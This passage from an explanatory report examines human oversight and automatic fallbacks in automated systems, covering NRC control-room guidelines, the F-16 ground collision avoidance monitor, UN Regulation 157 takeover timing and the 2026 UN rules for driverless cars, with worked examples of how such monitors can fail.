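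The general wording makes sense because the same article applies to software that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps to run a power grid, and no list of gauges and alarms would suit them all. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The NRC guidelines would be a good starting point for those standards, particularly the rules on marking unchecked data and on distinguishing measured values from calculated ones. An AI system's output is nearly always calculated, and its user often has no independent reading to compare it with.

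Article 14 is also less useful when stopping the automation is not enough. If the feedwater controller stops, somebody has to take control of the valve within a limited time. The NRC asks designers to provide a fallback, procedures for switching to manual control, and training in how the automation fails. The AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require anyone to show that those people can take over in the time available.

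### Would more indicators overload the operator?

One objection to adding indicators is that each new one competes with existing ones for operators' attention. Morrow and Hughes Green warn that digital displays can cause information overload and that operators can miss cues on crowded screens. Any false alarms from the new indicators would also make operators slower to respond to real ones.

The NRC guidelines grade alerts by urgency to limit the problem. A fault sounds an alarm in the control room only if an operator has to act immediately, and less urgent alerts can go to maintenance staff. Displays start with an overall view of the control system's health, and operators open more detailed screens when they need them.

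Grading would work well for the feedwater controller. Only five of the 22 conditions require the operator to take control, and all five require much the same action, so one alarm could cover them with a message such as "Feedwater valve in manual: use standby controller". The false level reading needs a mark on the display. The other 16 conditions can be reported to maintenance staff, although the eight silent ones first need a test that can detect them. Adding one alarm and one mark should not overload operators.

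Overload is harder to prevent when one cause produces many alerts at once. Suppose a power supply serves 30 controllers, and each sends three messages when the supply fails. The operator gets 90 messages just as he has to take over several valves. Grading the messages doesn't help much, because many of them may be urgent. One message that names the power supply and lists the affected controllers would be far more useful. But producing it requires software with an accurate record of which equipment shares which supply, and that software can itself fail or become out of date.

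Designers can test with crews whether the additions help. The NRC recommends including degraded controls in the simulator trials that applicants run before a new control room enters service. The most informative trial would give crews the same accident with and without the extra indicators, and measure how quickly they found the failed instrument and what else they missed while looking for it.

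## Automatic fallbacks in fighter jets and automated cars

Engineers have built fallbacks that work even if the operator does nothing, because better indicators don't help a pilot who has passed out or a driver who has fallen asleep. The F-16 fighter jet has software that pulls it out of a dive, and United Nations rules require some automated cars to stop by themselves if the driver ignores a request to take over.

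### How run-time assurance works

The F-16 software is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, well-tested monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a safe backup while recovery is still possible. The controller can be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network. The monitor checks the command and the vehicle's state, and it needs no information about how the controller produced the command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can therefore change the controller without verifying the monitor again.

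Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between allowed states and safe ones. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't in a safe one, because no brakes could stop it in time. A state is safe if the backup can keep the vehicle within the allowed states from then on. The monitor has to act before the vehicle leaves the safe states, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

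For an aircraft heading towards the ground, a monitor could switch to the backup when

$$h - v\,\tau - h_{\text{rec}} \le m$$

where h is the height above the terrain, v is the rate of descent, τ is the time until the monitor can next act, h_rec is the height the aircraft loses while recovering, and m is a safety margin. The left side is the height that would remain if the monitor waited for one more check.

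Suppose an aircraft is 600 m above the terrain, descending at 150 m/s, and needs 300 m to recover. Ignoring τ and m, it has (600 − 300) / 150 = 2 seconds left before it must pull up. For an equally hard pull-up, the height needed grows with the square of the rate of descent, so at 200 m/s the aircraft would need 533 m and have a third of a second left. An alarm set at a fixed height would therefore be too early for slow descents or too late for fast ones.

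Some monitors switch to the backup completely, and others change the command only as much as safety requires. If the controller commands a descent of 150 m/s and the fastest safe descent is 120 m/s, the second kind of monitor limits it to 120 m/s. Small corrections disturb the flight less, but they can hide a controller that is getting worse, much as the China Airlines autopilot hid a failing engine. Designers can prevent this by reporting how often the monitor intervenes and by how much.

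### An unconscious pilot over Arizona

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System entered service in autumn 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student pilot passed out over the Arizona desert during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have covered in about three seconds at the average speed of the dive.

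The student also had an attentive human monitor, his instructor, who was flying nearby. The instructor radioed him to recover as the student passed 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000, about when the software took over. At the dive's average speed, those three calls spanned about four seconds. The instructor had noticed the problem and knew what the student had to do, but he couldn't move the student's controls.

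The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying controllable aircraft into the ground, and claims the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three quarters of F-16 deaths.

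The count of saves is better evidence than the 98% figure, which is the laboratory's estimate for its own technology. Counting a save still requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious. The count also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

### Why the system waits

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose and nearly always pull out by themselves. A monitor that took over early would interrupt many of these dives. Suppose pilots begin to pull out with 5 seconds left on average, the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 second, and a pilot passes out in one of every 10,000 dives.

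| When the monitor takes over | Interruptions of conscious pilots | Share of takeovers in which the pilot is unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds left | About 228 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 seconds left | About 2 | About 30% |

Both settings save an unconscious pilot if the monitor's data are right. The later setting also interrupts conscious pilots only when they have delayed the recovery so long that they may need help, but it leaves less time to spare if the monitor's calculations are wrong.

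A distracted pilot still gets a chance to recover before the system takes over. In the Arizona dive, a voice called "altitude, altitude" just before 11,000 feet, about two seconds before the system acted. The system uses staged signals of the kind Woods and Sarter recommended and ends with an automatic action.

Avoiding needless takeovers should also make the system easier to trust. In the experiments on warnings, people learned to ignore alarms that were often false. Pilots can override the system, according to Defence Blog, and if it often took over without cause, they might do so out of habit, even when it was right to intervene. The saves are weak evidence of trust, since an unconscious pilot can't override the system. A better measure would be how often conscious pilots override it when it is right to intervene.

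### Ten seconds to take over a car

Automated lane keeping steers a car and controls its speed on motorways and similar roads, so the driver doesn't have to steer or brake unless the system signals them to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what must happen when the driver has to take over, for example because of roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. The table applies its main requirements to a car that stays at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, until it starts slowing to a stop.

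| Seconds after the request | Distance travelled | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | A visual signal appears with a sound, a vibration or both, and the car's screens stop showing films or other entertainment |
| 4 at the latest | 144 m | The warning becomes more urgent and includes a vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
| 10 at the earliest | 361 m | If the driver has not responded, the car starts a controlled stop |
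| About 19 | 524 m | The car is stationary, if it brakes at 4 m/s² throughout |

The car must keep driving until the driver responds. The autopilot on flight 447, by contrast, disconnected immediately and left two surprised pilots in control. When a handover is predictable, for instance at a motorway exit, a lane-keeping system must alert the driver early enough for the car to finish a controlled stop before the exit. By the figures in the table, the alert must come at least 524 m before the exit.

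Takeover times vary so much that some drivers will miss any fixed limit, and the controlled stop protects those who do. The regulation also requires the car to check beforehand whether the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. An available driver may still be paying no attention to the road, so when he responds to a request by taking hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that he is attentive, for example from the direction of his gaze, before it switches off.

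This check guards against an incomplete handover, in which neither the person nor the machine is properly in control. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One power plant, in which the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual operation was not completed and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

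Once the car has stopped, its hazard lights stay on and it can't move off without the driver. The driver also has to restart the engine before using automated lane keeping again, which discourages people from relying on the stop routinely.

The regulation first took effect in January 2021, according to a United Nations treaty record, with a top speed of 60 km/h. The 2023 version raised the limit to 130 km/h, but only cars that can change lanes during a controlled stop may exceed 60 km/h. The condition is sensible because a car stopped in a fast lane is in much more danger than one stopped in slow traffic.

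### Failures that shorten the ten seconds

The car may begin its controlled stop at once after a severe failure. The regulation recognises two kinds:

- **A severe failure of the lane-keeping system** is very unlikely but affects safe operation, such as the loss of an electronic control unit. A single failed sensor counts only if something else also makes the system unsafe.
- **A severe failure of the vehicle** would affect a human driver too. Examples are a loss of power, a brake failure and a sudden loss of tyre pressure.

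Manufacturers must declare which severe failures trigger an immediate stop. The car may then brake harder than usual, and the regulation allows for it being unable to meet all the other requirements, but it must still try to make a safe handover possible. This exception seems unavoidable, since a car with failing brakes can't wait ten seconds for the driver to respond. But it gives drivers the least time in some of the situations that are hardest to handle.

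Drivers cannot count on the ten seconds being uneventful. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or steer by itself, whether or not it has asked the driver to take over. The ten seconds also start only when the system detects that something is wrong. The regulation requires continuous self-checks, but a car at 130 km/h covers 36 m for every second that a fault goes unnoticed.

### New rules for cars without a driver

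The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two versions with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 lets countries recognise each other's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries to incorporate into their own laws.

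Regulation 185 was still pending in late 2026. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News (2026) had expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote.

The new UN rules divide automated driving features into those that need a "fallback user", who takes over on request, and those that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, a feature that needs a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before handing over control. If the user doesn't respond, or there isn't one, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", normally a controlled stop.

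Regulation 157 specifies times and braking rates, but the new rules leave much more to manufacturers. At a session in March 2026, the co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on companies' safety management, their documented safety arguments and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). Under the proposed guidance, the rules state when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition but not how or where. Acceptable endings include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

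This flexibility is reasonable, because a delivery van in a side street and a lorry on a motorway need different fallbacks. But a robotaxi that stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, as some did in Wuhan, could apparently count as having reached a mitigated risk condition. The engineering association SAE noted in April 2026 that the draft neither defined an unsafe place to stop nor required companies to report stops in one (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Without such reports, regulators can't tell whether cars are stopping in safe places.

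Countries were already discussing changes in autumn 2026, according to summaries of their papers on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group proposed that the car should fall back to a mitigated risk condition if the user is not properly engaged when the time for a handover runs out. If the user had asked for the handover, the car could resume driving itself. They also proposed that the car should not attempt a handover when there is too little time for one. Regulation 157 already has a similar rule for a driver who doesn't respond, so the proposal suggests that the new text is less clear on this point.

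Britain listed open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition and what a company must do after one. It also suggested considering requirements for cases where a car's expected remote help doesn't arrive. Such requirements would directly address what happened in the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars waited in traffic for answers that came late. A rule that only requires a company to provide remote staff would not help if every car needed them at once.

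### When the monitor shares the bad data

The same fault can cause both a controller and its automatic fallback to fail. In the earlier example, suppose a faulty reading puts the aircraft at 900 m when it is really at 600 m. The monitor calculates that 4 seconds remain before it must start the recovery. The aircraft falls 600 m in that time, so the recovery starts just as it hits the ground.

A backup monitor can lose much of its benefit if it shares a sensor with the controller. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor independently misses one such error in 1,000. Together they fail once in 10 million hours. If 1% of the controller's errors come from a sensor that also misleads the monitor, they fail together about once in 900,000 hours, or 11 times as often.

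Neither figure comes close to the standard for passenger aircraft, which Hobbs and colleagues give as less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They therefore warn that run-time assurance can't replace having some confidence in the controller itself.

Separate sensors of a different type are the best protection, because ice that blocks three speed probes is unlikely to also disable a radar altimeter. The monitor can also compare readings and act when they seriously disagree. That works well for a car, which can slow down while the data are in doubt. But an aircraft may need to pull up if one altimeter is right and fly level if the other is, so the monitor can't determine the right action from the disagreement alone.

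The monitor's predictions can also be wrong even when its sensors are accurate. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from a mathematical model no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from the model. A damaged or heavily loaded aircraft might need 360 m to recover instead of 300. Engineers can allow for this by planning for the worst case in a realistic range. In the example, the monitor would then have 1.6 seconds left instead of 2. Wider ranges protect against more surprises, but they make the monitor intervene earlier and interrupt more normal flights.

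Mascherona and colleagues list several other ways a handover signal can fail. The machine may misread the signs that it needs help, stop checking for them before the handover is complete, or request help only once the process is critical. Better sensors don't fix all of these, and testers need to check the timing of the whole sequence.

### When there is nowhere safe to go

Run-time assurance works only if the backup can reach a safe state, and there may not be one. A car that loses power on a bridge without a shoulder can only stop in traffic. At night it becomes a stationary obstacle, like the vehicles that the two Fords using BlueCruise hit. Regulation 157 allows for this by requiring the stopping place that reduces risk the most "under the given circumstances", which does not have to be safe. Changing lanes to reach a better place also requires working sensors and a gap in traffic.

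The controller can avoid some of these situations by checking beforehand whether its fallback would work there. A robotaxi could wait to enter a junction until there is room to exit on the other side, and a car with a weakening battery could pull over before a long tunnel. Both examples apply the distinction between allowed and safe states while other options are still available.

A temporary fallback can also be useful. An aircraft can't stop, but it can often fly steadily for a while. On flight 447, the BEA's simulation indicated that the aircraft's pitch and altitude would have changed little if the pilot had left the stick alone. A backup that kept the wings level and held the existing pitch and engine power, without using the speed readings, might therefore have given the crew a minute to find the right procedure. It would have worked because the aircraft was in steady cruise with plenty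 of height, but it could be fatal during an approach to a runway near mountains.

### When the boundary is hard to define

The F-16 system has a clear boundary to enforce, because the aircraft must not hit the ground, which doesn't move, but a car in a city has to avoid people whose movements it can't know in advance.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m from a car's path, the car needs half a second to react, and it can brake at 8 m/s². The monitor wants to be certain that the car can either stop in time or pass before the pedestrian reaches its path. Ignoring the length of the car, its speed must not exceed

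$$v_{\max} = 2a\left(\frac{d}{w} - t_r\right)$$

where a is the braking rate, d is the pedestrian's distance from the path, w is the pedestrian's speed and t_r is the reaction time. If the pedestrian might walk out at 1.5 m/s, the limit is 48 km/h. If the pedestrian might run at 3 m/s, it is under 10 km/h. The braking calculation is the same in both cases, and only the assumption about people has changed. A monitor that always assumed the worst would make city driving impractical, and one that assumed people stay on the pavement would have failed in Tempe.

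Learned systems make the boundary even harder to specify. To recognise a pedestrian, the monitor may itself need a neural network, and engineers then have to verify the same kind of complex software that the monitor was supposed to make safe. Some newer cars use a single AI model for everything from interpreting camera images to choosing how to drive. Such a model may not produce a separate list of detected objects that a monitor could check. Japan has raised the use of these models with the UN group because investigators have limited insight into how they make decisions and can struggle to trace the cause of a crash.

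The most convincing reply is that the monitor can do a simpler job than the controller. It has to detect that something solid may enter the car's path, and brake. It doesn't have to plan a route, interpret every sign or know whether an object is a bicycle or a vehicle. Volvo's factory braking system, which Uber had switched off, did roughly this job and avoided the pedestrian in most of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash. An independent monitor won't catch every error a learned controller makes, but manufacturers can test it separately and leave it on when they update the controller.
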